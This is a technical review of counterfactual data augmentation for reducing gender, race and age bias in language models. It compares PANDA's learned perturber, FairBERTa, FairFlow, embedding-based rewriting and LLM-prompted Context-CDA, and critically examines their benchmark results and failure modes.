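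PANDA covers three gender categories (man, woman, and non-binary or unspecified), six racial groups from the US census and five age groups. Gender accounts for 70% of the rewrites, race for 14.7% and age for 14.6%. Words such as "surgeon" and "pink" stay unchanged because they are linked to one gender only by stereotype, and the rewrites are meant to break such links.

Some inference passages occur several times in the source data, so different workers sometimes received the same passage, word and target. Their rewrites agreed on 95% of the words and were identical in 74% of cases. Many of the differences are harmless. For example, "King Victor" and "King Jacob" are equally good male versions of "Queen Victoria".

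The rewrites are of lower quality than this agreement suggests. Four experts checked 300 of them, with two experts on each, and at least one of the two found an incomplete or incorrect change in 25.7%. Usually the worker had missed a pronoun in a long passage. In 18%, an expert found typing errors or unnatural wording, such as "her young adult parents" for "her parents". Some rewrites had both kinds of problem. A generator trained on PANDA also trains on these mistakes.

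### What the perturber takes in and writes

The perturber is a version of BART, a language model that turns one text into another, with 406 million parameters. Its input is a word from the passage, a target attribute, a separator and the passage. Training on PANDA, which took about four hours on eight graphics processors, raised the probability the model assigns to the human rewrite. The researchers also tried T5, which did slightly better on some measures of quality but generated text 16 times as slowly, a serious drawback for rewriting a whole pretraining corpus.

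The first two examples below come from the documentation of the released model, Meta's *The Perturber*, and the last is from PANDA. Meta trained the released model separately from the one in the paper, with the same settings.

| Word and target | Original | Perturber's output |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice", man | To her girlfriend Jen, Alice was a doting mother, loving girlfriend and talented actress. | To his girlfriend Jen, Alan was a doting father, loving partner and talented actor. |
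| "Asian", Black | The Asian students association often hosted anime nights ... | The Black students association often hosted anime nights ... |
| "eleven", aged 18 to 44 | ... eleven years old ... to rival most boys my age | ... twenty years old ... to rival most men my age |

In Alice's sentence, the perturber changes the name, the pronoun and three nouns together and leaves "Jen" unchanged. A word list would need an entry for each word changed. In the last example, the perturber's rewrite is better than the human one, in which the worker changed the age to eighteen but kept "boys". Swapping word pairs could hardly change an age like this.

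### A word list still chooses what to change

To alter a dataset, Qian and colleagues apply the perturber to one passage at a time:

1. A program finds every word in the passage that is on the list of demographic terms.
2. It pairs each of these words with every other attribute of the same kind. "Lady", for example, can become a man or a non-binary person.
3. It draws one of the pairs at random, each with equal probability.
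4. The perturber rewrites the passage for that word and attribute, and the result replaces the original.

The learned generator therefore still depends on a word list. If a text identifies someone as a woman only by a first name that the list lacks, the program never selects her. But a gap in the list matters less than it does in a word swap, because the perturber can change unlisted words too, as long as one listed word, such as "she", refers to the person.

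The draw also favours attributes with many values. There are six racial groups, so a racial term has five possible targets, while a gendered word has only two. If a passage contains only "lady" and "Asian", the chance that its racial term changes is 5/7. For fine-tuning data, the researchers used a different sampling method to ensure that changes of race occur often enough.

The procedure keeps the dataset the same size, as counterfactual data substitution (CDS) does. But CDS alters a random half of the texts, while this procedure tries to alter every passage that contains a listed word and never chooses the original attribute as the replacement. This can over-correct. Suppose 90 of 100 mentions of nurses use "she" and 10 use "he". If each changes to one of the other two genders at random, the result is, on average, 5 "she", 45 "he" and 50 "they".

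In practice the correction is weaker, because a pretraining passage often mentions several people and only one of them changes. The paper gives the length of these passages as 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and FairBERTa's page on Hugging Face gives it as 512. If one mention in five changes, 73 of the 100 nurses are still "she", 17 are "he" and 10 are "they". In general, if p is the original share of "she" and f is the fraction of mentions that change, the new share is

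p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f/2.

The three genders end up equally common when f is two thirds, regardless of p. For passages about one person, drawing the new attribute from all three genders, including the original, would achieve this. With the actual procedure, the balance depends on how many people a passage mentions.

### Closer to human rewrites than two rule systems

Qian and colleagues compared the perturber with two rule systems on human rewrites from PANDA that they had set aside for testing. The first, *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022), is a library that distorts images, sound, video and text to test how robust models are. One of its 16 text functions swaps gendered words. The second, *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), is a toolkit with 20 general and 60 task-specific ways of altering text to expose a model's weaknesses.

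BLEU and ROUGE-2 measure how many short word sequences the output shares with the human rewrite, with a maximum score of 100. The last column is the average number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the output into the human rewrite.

| System | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturber | 86.7 | 90.9 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 87.2 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 78.3 | 9.25 |

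The paper illustrates the difference with a sentence about a woman who kisses a friend's cheek and then slides in beside her. The table shows how each system handled its beginning and its end:

| Version | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Original | she bent over to kiss her friends cheek | next to her |
| TextFlint | unchanged | unchanged |
| AugLy | he bent over to kiss him friends cheek | next to him |
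| Perturber | He bent over to kiss his friends cheek | next to her |

AugLy changed every "her" to "him", and TextFlint made no changes. The perturber's rewrite is correct except for an apostrophe that was already missing from the original. It kept the last "her", which must refer to the friend because a person can't slide in next to herself.

The comparison favours the perturber in several ways. It was trained on other rewrites by the same pool of workers, so it also learned to make edits unrelated to gender, race or age, such as correcting capital letters. PANDA also includes changes of race and age, whereas AugLy's function swaps gendered words.

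Both rule systems are also weak baselines, because their developers built them mainly to test models rather than to balance training text, and better rules had existed for years. The grammatical swap of Lu and colleagues uses parts of speech to choose between "his" and "him", so it would have written "his friends cheek", although it would also have changed the last "her". The 2019 name swap changes first names together with pronouns. But Qian and colleagues point out that any set of rules will struggle with some edits. For example, a rule that treats "white" as a racial term can turn a white shirt into an Asian shirt.

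### FairBERTa against RoBERTa

FairBERTa has the same design as the base version of RoBERTa but was trained on rewritten text. Qian and colleagues trained one version on 16GB of books and Wikipedia articles, and another on 160GB that also included news, stories and other web pages. Training the larger version took about three days on 256 graphics processors. They compared the smaller version with a RoBERTa model they trained on the unaltered 16GB of text. They compared the larger one with the public RoBERTa model from 2019, so those two models may differ in ways other than the rewriting.

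One of their measures was new. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, put nearly 600 descriptions of people into template sentences to create HolisticBias, a dataset of more than 450,000 prompts. Qian and colleagues, who share two authors with that paper, took pairs of descriptions of the same kind, such as two ages, and tested whether the model gave sentences with one a significantly different likelihood from sentences with the other. The score is the percentage of pairs with a significant difference, so lower is fairer. These are some of the results for the larger models, including two that got worse:

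| Measure | RoBERTa, 160GB | FairBERTa, 160GB |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT and SEAT, significant associations | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race (50 is no preference) | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 36.4% | 41.7% |

The 16GB models show a similar pattern. The number of significant WEAT and SEAT associations fell from 17 to 11, and their average effect size fell from 0.73 to 0.62. Significant associations fell from six to four for gender and from nine to five for race. Overall scores on HolisticBias also improved. CrowS-Pairs scores did not improve, which Qian and colleagues attribute mostly to a worse result for age.

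Results for age were also poor on other measures. In the 16GB models, the number of significant age associations in WEAT and SEAT stayed at two, and their average effect size rose from 0.71 to 0.87. Two associations are weak evidence alone, but the larger model's HolisticBias score is consistent with them. The researchers suggest that age is hard because people can express it in so many ways. For example, "I was born 25 years ago" reveals an age without using any word that a word list would contain.

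The race score on CrowS-Pairs is harder to explain. This part of the benchmark has 516 pairs, so a model with no preference would score between about 46 and 54 in 95% of cases. RoBERTa's score is just inside that range and FairBERTa's is outside it, but the two differ by only about 19 pairs. Qian and colleagues suspect that faulty pairs in CrowS-Pairs cause some of the disagreement between measures.

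Chance could also explain both the improvements and the setbacks. Each comparison uses one FairBERTa model and one RoBERTa model, and Sellam and colleagues found that BERT models trained on the same text can differ widely in bias. The fall in WEAT and SEAT associations is the most convincing result because it appears at both model sizes.

### Fine-tuning on rewritten data and the fairscore

Few users can afford to pretrain a model again, so Qian and colleagues also tried rewriting only the data for fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task. They call this fairtuning. The perturber rewrites the examples without changing their labels or the size of the dataset.

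They used six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks are to determine whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether one text implies another (RTE), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

To measure fairness on these tasks, they introduced the fairscore. For a classifier f and a set X of test examples that mention a gender, race or age, it is

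F(f, X) = |{x in X : f(x) ≠ f(x̃)}| / |X|,

where x̃ is the perturber's rewrite of x. In other words, it is the percentage of predictions that change when the person in the text changes. Despite the name, a lower fairscore is better. STS-B has no fairscore because its answers are numbers on a scale.

The table shows the 16GB models. The GLUE column is the average score on all six tasks, and the other columns are fairscores.

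| Model | Fine-tuning data | GLUE | CoLA | SST-2 | QQP | RTE | QNLI | Mean fairscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | original | 83.0 | 6.30 | 4.08 | 7.72 | 8.06 | 2.23 | 5.68 |
| RoBERTa | rewritten | 83.5 | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 4.84 | 2.35 | 3.27 |
| FairBERTa | original | 83.6 | 6.30 | 2.55 | 5.26 | 7.30 | 2.29 | 4.74 |
| FairBERTa | rewritten | 82.9 | 5.25 | 4.08 | 2.88 | 2.73 | 1.64 | 3.32 |

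Neither kind of rewriting changed average accuracy much; all four averages were within a point of each other. Individual tasks varied more. On RTE, fine-tuning on rewritten data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 71.1% to 75.8% and lowered FairBERTa's from 74.7% to 71.5%. RTE is a small dataset, so much of this change may be noise. For the public 160GB RoBERTa model, the GLUE average fell from 84.6 to 83.8.

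Rewriting the fine-tuning data lowered RoBERTa's mean fairscore by 2.4 points, whereas switching to FairBERTa, which was pretrained on rewritten data, lowered it by 0.9. Fine-tuning FairBERTa on rewritten data was no better on average than fine-tuning RoBERTa on it, although it gave the best results on QQP, RTE and QNLI. After fine-tuning on rewritten data, the 160GB version of FairBERTa had the lowest mean of any model, but its 3.19 was barely below the small RoBERTa model's 3.27. Fine-tuning took at most 45 minutes per task on eight processors. Pretraining on rewritten data takes much more computation and added very little by this measure.

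Some of these differences come from only a few predictions. The SST-2 test data has 872 sentences, and the perturber changed 22.5% of them, or about 196. A fairscore of 2.55 therefore means five predictions changed, and 4.08 means eight did.

### The perturber on both sides of the test

The low fairscores after fairtuning have a simpler explanation than fairness. The perturber rewrote both the training data and the test data, so the classifier was trained on exactly the kind of change that the test makes. Lu and colleagues gave their models the same advantage when they used the naive swap to produce both the training copies and the test pairs.

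The perturber also corrects spelling and capitalization, and it sometimes makes mistakes, as when it turned "a black Austin Powers" into "A Asian Austin Powers". If a classifier changes its answer because of a correction or a wrong article, the fairscore counts the change as bias, even though on a grammar test such as CoLA the new answer could be right. Training on the perturber's output teaches the classifier to ignore these side effects, which would improve the fairscore without making the classifier fairer to people. The fairscore also can't detect bias linked to words that the perturber never changes. Test pairs written by people, or by a different generator, would be stronger evidence.

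The fairscore also assumes that the rewrite leaves the correct answer unchanged, but Qian and colleagues give a counterexample. "John saw his aunt" does not imply "John saw his uncle", but if the rewrite changes "aunt" to "uncle", the sentences become identical and the first does imply the second. To see how often the correct answer changes, an expert labelled 25 rewritten examples from each of five tasks. The labels matched the originals for 116 of the 125. All nine mismatches were in QNLI and QQP, and most came from errors in the original data. The assumption is therefore reasonable for most examples, but 25 per task is too few to rule out an error rate of several percent, which is about the size of the fairscores.

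### The missing comparison with swapped text

PANDA provides good evidence that a trained generator writes more human-like copies than AugLy or TextFlint. The experiments with FairBERTa provide some evidence that rewritten text makes a model less biased on several measures. Qian and colleagues did not pretrain any model on text altered by rules, so their results can't show that better copies make fairer models.

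FairBERTa's training text differs from RoBERTa's in several ways. Men and women appear in different proportions, non-binary people appear more often, race and age vary, and the perturber has cleaned up some spelling. Word swaps could change the proportions of men and women without a generator, and they reduced bias when Webster and colleagues applied them to BERT. This study therefore doesn't show how much of FairBERTa's improvement depends on fluent rewrites.

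A third 16GB model, trained on the same books and articles altered by a good rule system, would have helped to separate these effects. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) later made such a comparison with a much smaller model and found that the perturber's text reduced bias more than word swapping did.

### False facts and large claims

A fluent rewrite can also be factually wrong. One passage in PANDA is about the young Queen Victoria before her marriage to Albert. The perturber turns her into "King Victor" and changes the pronouns correctly, but Albert remains the king's future husband. In a passage about the battle of Bannockburn in 1314, it replaces the Scots advancing on the English army with "the Blacks". That rewrite also confuses nationality with race, an error the experts found fairly often in PANDA.

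At least one of the two experts marked a changed fact in 44.7% of the 300 human rewrites they checked. Most of these changes are harmless, but the researchers estimate that 5.7% of the dataset contains a false statement that could offend a marginalised group. An automatic toxicity classifier was little help in finding the worst cases, such as one in which "white supremacy" had become "cherokee supremacy", so the researchers looked through the changed phrases by hand and deleted 43 examples. If the 5.7% estimate is right, about 5,600 rewrites contained such statements, and nearly all of them are still in the dataset.

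Qian and colleagues argue that research has no strict duty to reproduce the world as it is, and that a text could well describe a non-binary person as the first human on the moon. But they don't recommend rewriting the data for every task. As with the name swap, false facts matter most for models that answer questions. The GLUE results provide little evidence about this risk because the tasks mostly test how well a model understands the sentences it is given, and few require knowledge of real people.

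The researchers also warn against "fairwashing", or using an incomplete test to declare a model safe. They worry that the names FairBERTa and fairscore could encourage this, and they describe their work as something of an existence proof for rewriting text with a neural model. Meta AI's publicity was bolder: *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022) describes "clear strides toward demonstrably fairer NLP models" that can represent everyone respectfully. FairBERTa's results do not support such a broad claim, because its scores were worse for age and for one measure of race.

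## Generators trained without human rewrites

Collecting PANDA took hundreds of crowdworkers five months, and it covers only three attributes in English. Training a generator this way for another language or attribute would require new human rewrites. Rules based on word lists can produce millions of pairs of original and altered sentences at almost no cost, so several researchers have trained generators on those pairs instead. But it isn't obvious why such a generator should alter sentences better than the rules it learned from.

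### What a model can learn from faulty rules

The simplest evidence comes from a related task, making English text gender-neutral. *They, Them, Theirs* used rules to change "he" and "she" to "they" in 15 million Wikipedia sentences, with a parser to find the verbs that also had to change, and then trained a neural model on the resulting pairs. On 500 test sentences, the model had a word error rate of 0.99%, compared with 0.63% for the rules. But nearly half of the model's mistakes involved rare items such as emojis and lost spaces, and it avoided some of the rules' grammatical errors. For example, the rules produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark" because the parser missed the second verb, while the model correctly wrote "dance".

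Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, used the same approach with different rules and 2.26 million Reddit sentences, and got a clearer result. They counted the errors by hand. The rules made 21 errors in 3,167 WinoBias sentences, and the model trained on the rules' output made none. The model also made fewer errors than the rules in 500 subtitles (8 versus 24) and in 500 Reddit sentences (6 versus 43).

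A model can do better than its training examples if their errors are irregular. Suppose the rules change "her" to "their" in 95% of the sentences where that is right and wrongly change it to "them" in the other 5%. If nothing in the sentences predicts the errors, training pushes the model to give "their" a probability of 0.95. If the model always writes the most probable word, it then gets all of these sentences right.

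When the rules make the same error every time, a model trained on their output has no examples of the correct change. The name swap of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, for example, still lacks "himself" and "herself", so someone has to repair the examples before training.

### Repairing the copies before training

In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders give two examples of what the name swap does to real biographies. A woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" becomes a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", and Laura, who taught herself some programming, becomes Anthony, who taught "herself". They applied the swap to Wikipedia text and repaired the copies in three steps:

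1. ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect replaced words, finds the words that don't fit their context, and the program blanks them out. "The men are duchesses" becomes "The men are ...".
2. BART, which learned to fill gaps during its pretraining, writes one or more words in each blank.
3. A BERT classifier that recognises gender discards the copies that still seem to be about the original gender.

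The first two steps add information that the word list lacks. ELECTRA and BART were trained on enough ordinary text to detect that "herself" is unlikely after "Anthony" and "his".

Tokpo and Calders then trained another copy of BART to turn the originals into the repaired copies. The training loss has two parts:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ ... yₜ₋₁, x) − log P(opposite gender | output).

The first part rewards the generator for predicting each word yₜ of the repaired copy from the original text x and the copy's preceding words. The second comes from the discriminator, a small network trained beforehand to recognise gender and then kept fixed. It penalises the generator if the output still seems to be about the original gender, even when the training copy contains that mistake.

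Adding the second part is technically awkward because training relies on calculating how a tiny change in the generator's weights would affect the loss, and such a change usually doesn't alter which words the generator chooses. The discriminator therefore takes as input the generator's scores for every word in its vocabulary, which change smoothly, instead of the chosen words.

The finished generator corrected many of the swap's mistakes. In a biography where the swap had changed "he" to "she" but left the name "Mark", the generator changed the name to "Helen". It also made unwanted changes, turning a comment about so-called "Conservatives" into one about "libertarians" and a bachelor's degree in nursing into a master's. Like the swap, it left a comment about "feminists" unchanged.

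The repair step could also introduce stereotypes, since ELECTRA might flag "nurse" as an error in a sentence about a man. Tokpo and Calders did not test for this.

They measured bias with two classifiers. One separates male-dominated from female-dominated occupations in Bias-in-Bios, and the other detects toxic comments in Jigsaw, a dataset from the Civil Comments platform. They chose training texts in which gender strongly predicted the label, to make differences between the methods easier to see. The table shows the gaps between men and women in the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

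| Copies added | Biographies, TPR gap | Biographies, FPR gap | Comments, TPR gap | Comments, FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| Word swap without names | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Word swap with names | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.126 |
| Generator | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.161 |

The generator was slightly better than the name swap on biographies but worse on comments. Each of the three methods removed most of the gap in comments and about 40 to 60% of the gap in biographies.

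### How FairFlow builds a word list from one pair

The 2023 generator still depends on a word list that people compiled. Tokpo and Calders (2024) try to avoid this in *FairFlow*. The user supplies a single pair of words, such as "she" and "he", and the system does the rest in four steps.

To find gendered words, the system uses BERT to compute an embedding for every occurrence of "she" and "he" in a large body of text, most of it from Wikipedia. It trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart. It then applies this network to all other words and keeps those that the network assigns to one gender with high confidence in at least one context.

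**Finding a partner for each word.** Information about gender is spread across the numbers in an embedding. A second network learns to convert each embedding into a new list of the same length in which only the first k numbers encode gender. It is trained on pairs of words of the same gender to make their first k numbers similar. The conversion can also be reversed. To find the partner of "actress", the system replaces the first k numbers with the average for male words, converts the result back into an ordinary embedding and finds the word that matches it. Different occurrences of "actress" may give different answers, so the system uses the most frequent one.

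**Making and repairing the copies.** The system swaps words using the new list, and ELECTRA and BART repair the results as before.

**Training the generator.** BART learns to turn the originals into the repaired copies. FairFlow drops the gender filter and the discriminator.

The automatic list includes "himself" and "herself", and less obvious pairs such as "soprano" and "tenor". It also strangely maps "Jesus" to "Mary" and "human" to "female", so a swap could turn "human rights" into "female rights" unless the repair step catches it. The system still uses some manual lists, since it takes additional pairs of names from Hall Maudslay and colleagues.

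In principle, the same steps work for any attribute that a pair of words can describe. Starting from "catholic" and "muslim", FairFlow changed a sentence about a man's conversion to Roman Catholicism into one about his conversion to Sunni Islam. But Tokpo and Calders measured bias only for gender and in English.

### FairFlow against the word swap

They compared five sets of training data: the original text alone, the name swap, BART trained on unrepaired swaps, and two versions of FairFlow. The first repairs the copies but uses the manual word list, and the second is the full system. They left out the perturber because it changes one person at a time, whereas FairFlow changes everyone in a text.

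The third dataset, ECHR, contains the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier predicts whether the accused state is in Central and Eastern Europe. The researchers left the training data fairly balanced by gender, as a baseline.

In the table, lower perplexity under GPT-2 is supposed to indicate more fluent text. "Gender changed" is a classifier's estimate of how often the copy has the opposite gender to the original.

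| Dataset and copies | Perplexity | Gender changed | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias-in-Bios** | | | | | |
| None (original text) | 41.0 | – | 91.2% | 0.133 | 0.151 |
| Name swap | 43.5 | 98.6% | 92.5% | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| BART trained on swaps | 47.6 | 98.7% | 92.6% | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| FairFlow, manual list | 42.8 | 98.9% | 93.0% | 0.044 | 0.065 |
| FairFlow, automatic list | 39.9 | 98.5% | 92.8% | 0.057 | 0.070 |
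| **Jigsaw** | | | | | |
| None (original text) | 69.7 | – | 88.5% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| Name swap | 76.4 | 79.0% | 90.3% | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| BART trained on swaps | 83.8 | 78.5% | 90.6% | 0.025 | 0.060 |
| FairFlow, manual list | 65.8 | 78.0% | 90.8% | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| FairFlow, automatic list | 64.0 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| **ECHR** | | | | | |
| None (original text) | 32.9 | – | 97.6% | 0.000 | 0.0 |
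| Name swap | 33.7 | 75.1% | 97.8% | 0.030 | 0.0 |
| BART trained on swaps | 39.9 | 71.1% | 97.4% | 0.010 | 0.0 |
| FairFlow, manual list | 33.7 | 74.7% | 98.1% | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| FairFlow, automatic list | 33.3 | 76.5% | 98.3% | 0.010 | 0.0 |

The paper also reports F1 scores of about 50 for all of these classifiers. Ordinary F1 scores can't be that low when accuracy is around 90% on a balanced test set, so the reported scores are probably wrong or use an unusual definition.

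The full FairFlow system did not reduce bias more than the name swap overall. The swap had the smaller TPR gap on biographies and the smaller TPR and FPR gaps on comments. FairFlow's FPR gap was 0.001 smaller on biographies, and its TPR gap was 0.020 smaller on ECHR, where the untreated classifier had no gap.

FairFlow's result on comments may be weaker because it changed the gender in fewer of them, about 71% compared with 79% for the swap.

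FairFlow with the manual list did better. Its gaps were smaller than the swap's wherever the two differed, and it was more accurate on all three datasets. So repairing the copies seems to help, but building the word list automatically reduces the benefit.

These differences are small, though. The biographies test has 4,000 texts, balanced by gender and label, so the difference between TPR gaps of 0.055 and 0.057 amounts to about two biographies. On the 1,000 test comments, the difference between 0.010 and 0.040 amounts to seven or eight comments. Tokpo and Calders report one result for each method, and repeating the training could change how the methods rank. By contrast, adding copies of any kind cut the TPR gap on biographies by more than half. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) also found that a simple swap can beat a learned generator.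 Swapping pronouns reduced the difference in accuracy between genders from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points, while copies from a language model reduced it to 1.9.

Tokpo and Calders found that BART trained on unrepaired swaps repeated the swap's mistakes, and its text had a higher perplexity than the swap's on every dataset. In a biography of a beauty queen, both the swap and BART turned the woman into a man who had won "Miss Earth", while FairFlow changed the title to "Mr Earth".

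The effect of these errors on bias is less clear. In the 2023 experiments, generators trained on unrepaired swaps performed poorly. With the discriminator, such a generator changed the gender of only 66% of the biographies and left a TPR gap of 0.097. Without it, the figures were 51% and 0.162. In 2024, nearly the same procedure changed the gender of 98.7% of the biographies and left a gap of 0.051. The papers don't explain the difference. The 2023 tables also give identical word-embedding scores, to six decimal places, for generators trained in different ways, so they may contain a copying error.

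### Changing gender in the embedding

A third method needs neither human rewrites nor word pairs. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, convert a whole biography into one embedding, change the gender there and turn the result back into text. If s is the original text, enc the model that computes the embedding and f the change of gender, the copy is

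s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s))).

The difficult part is computing enc⁻¹, because many details of a text are hard to recover from its embedding. One model makes a first guess at the text. A second model compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding and revises the text to bring the two closer. In this experiment, it repeats this step 20 times.

The researchers tried three versions of f. LEACE removes information so that a linear classifier can no longer detect gender. MiMiC shifts the embeddings of one gender so that their average and spread match those of the other. MiMiC+ pushes them further in the same direction.

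The method needs only texts with gender labels, which Bias-in-Bios already has. It should therefore change subtler signs of gender than names and pronouns, without anyone having to list them. The researchers added the counterfactual copies to the original biographies, trained RoBERTa-based classifiers to recognise 28 occupations, and compared them with a classifier trained on biographies without explicit gender words. They measured the gender gap as the root mean square, across occupations, of the difference in true positive rate between men and women, so large differences count more. The results are averages over three training runs.

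| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4% | 79.6 | 14.3 |
| Gender words removed | 85.3% | 77.8 | 11.2 |
| Reconstructed without changing gender | 81.5% | 72.1 | 13.7 |
| Originals and LEACE copies | 86.6% | 81.8 | 13.0 |
| Originals and MiMiC copies | 86.1% | 80.9 | 12.1 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ copies | 85.8% | 80.3 | 10.6 |

Only MiMiC+ reduced the gap more than removing gender words did, and only by 0.6 points. All three kinds of copies gave higher accuracy than removing the words, but they also doubled the amount of training text, which may explain part of the gain. Avitan and colleagues did not test a word swap, so the experiment doesn't show whether their method, which is more complicated than a swap, is worth the extra effort.

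The reported accuracies may be too high. The paper gives the same counts, 7,578 men and 6,982 women, for the short biographies in the development set and for the classifiers' training data. It tests the classifiers on the whole development set of 39,369 biographies. If both descriptions are correct, more than a third of the test biographies were also in the training data.

### Fluent copies with new stereotypes

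Avitan and colleagues asked people to judge 100 pairs of originals and copies for each type of change. MiMiC usually changed the gender. The annotators judged the subject to be a man in 82% of the copies of women's biographies, and a woman in 86% of the copies of men's.

Annotators preferred the original in fewer than half of the comparisons, so the paper concludes that the copies' grammar was no worse. But this counts ties against the original. When MiMiC changed women to men, 57 of the 100 comparisons were ties, and the original won 37 of the other 43. The originals also won more often than the copies for every other type of change.

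Perplexity is misleading here because it measures how predictable a text is, not whether it preserves the original's meaning. Turning the biographies into embeddings and back, without changing gender, cut their perplexity under GPT-2 from 104.7 to 52.6. But it also altered places and numbers, and training on the reconstructed texts lowered the classifier's accuracy by almost five points. This also weakens the evidence for FairFlow's fluency, since its copies of biographies and comments were more predictable than the originals. A stereotyped sentence may be more predictable than an unstereotyped one, so a generator could even score better by adding stereotypes.

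The embedding method, MiMiC+, changed more than gender. When it rewrote the biography of Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer, as a woman's, it added a practice in family law, "spousal care" and child custody, none of which the original mentioned. In female versions of male doctors' biographies, it often replaced "Dr." with "Ms", and in one it changed "MD" to "RN" (registered nurse). Embeddings encode gender together with everything that correlates with it, so changing a text's gender also changes its occupation. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, also found that common ways of editing a model's representations have considerable side effects.

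These stereotyped copies still made the classifier fairer, and MiMiC+, which exaggerates stereotypes the most, reduced the gap the most. This is probably because the copies keep their labels. The woman with a nurse's credentials is still labeled a physician, so the classifier learns that language typical of women's biographies can describe a physician. It also learns to ignore some real evidence about the occupation, which would explain why MiMiC+ gave the lowest accuracy of the three. A language model trained on the same copies would have no such labels, only more text that links women to nursing and family law.

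*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the training data unchanged, so mislabelled training copies are not a problem. When a text needs classifying, another model writes a version of it for each gender, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's predictions for all versions. In many cases this worked almost as well as training on balanced data. But the method still requires edits that change only gender. If the female version of a doctor's biography describes a nurse, the average will be wrong.

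## Prompted large language models as rewriters

Tokpo and Calders had to train their generators on pairs of sentences, and Avitan and colleagues needed texts labelled by gender. A large language model that follows instructions needs neither, because a user can ask it for an altered copy. This makes fluent and varied copies easy to produce, but the model has its own biases and tendencies, and it may change more than the user asked for.

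### Context-CDA: a word swap followed by a rewrite

Further training on swapped text often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, suspect that this is because swapped sentences are too simple and too unlike the text the model originally learned from. Their method, Context-CDA, has four steps:

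1. A word list exchanges the gendered words in a collection of news commentary.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, rephrases each swapped sentence so that it contains more context.
3. The smaller model whose bias they want to reduce scores how uncertain it is about each rewrite, and a program discards the most uncertain 30%.
4. The smaller model trains further on the remaining rewrites.

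The word list still determines whose gender changes. Llama may make a clumsy swap read more naturally, but its task is to add context, not to find people the list doesn't cover.

### Semantic entropy as a filter

The uncertainty score is called semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, developed it to detect when a model's answer to a question is unreliable. Ordinary entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many different outputs, even if they all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy first adds up the probabilities of outputs with the same meaning:

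SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where c runs over the meanings.

For example, suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Both kinds of entropy are 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy stays at 0.94, but semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because there are now only two meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model trained on natural language inference decides whether two outputs mean the same thing by checking whether each implies the other. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand, this check was right in 93 to 96% of cases.

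Context-CDA filters its copies by having a language model generate several rephrasings of each one. The filter keeps a copy if its rephrasings all mean roughly the same thing, which gives the copy low entropy. It is likely to remove a copy whose rephrasings diverge in meaning, because that copy was probably vague or confusing.

A copy with low entropy can still have the wrong gender or contain stereotypes. The filter could even work against its purpose, because a biased model may be less certain about a sentence with a male midwife than about one with a female midwife, and the filter would then discard more of the copies that contradict the stereotype. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used a similar tendency when they had GPT-2 reject implausible swaps in hateful posts, but their aim was to avoid wrong labels. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove valuable complex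 examples, but they don't report which examples it removed.

### Better language modelling, similar bias

They tested five models and report exact scores for two. In the table, the ideal value is 50 for the stereotype score and for CrowS-Pairs, and higher is better in the other two columns.

| Model | Treatment | StereoSet, stereotype score | StereoSet, language modelling | StereoSet, combined (icat) | CrowS-Pairs |
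|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| | plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | none | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| | plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA brought the stereotype score only about one point closer to 50 than plain CDA did. On CrowS-Pairs, its advantage for BERT was about four of the 262 gender pairs. For GPT-2, plain CDA's score was closer to 50 by about two pairs, which contradicts the paper's statement that Context-CDA did better on every intrinsic measure. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

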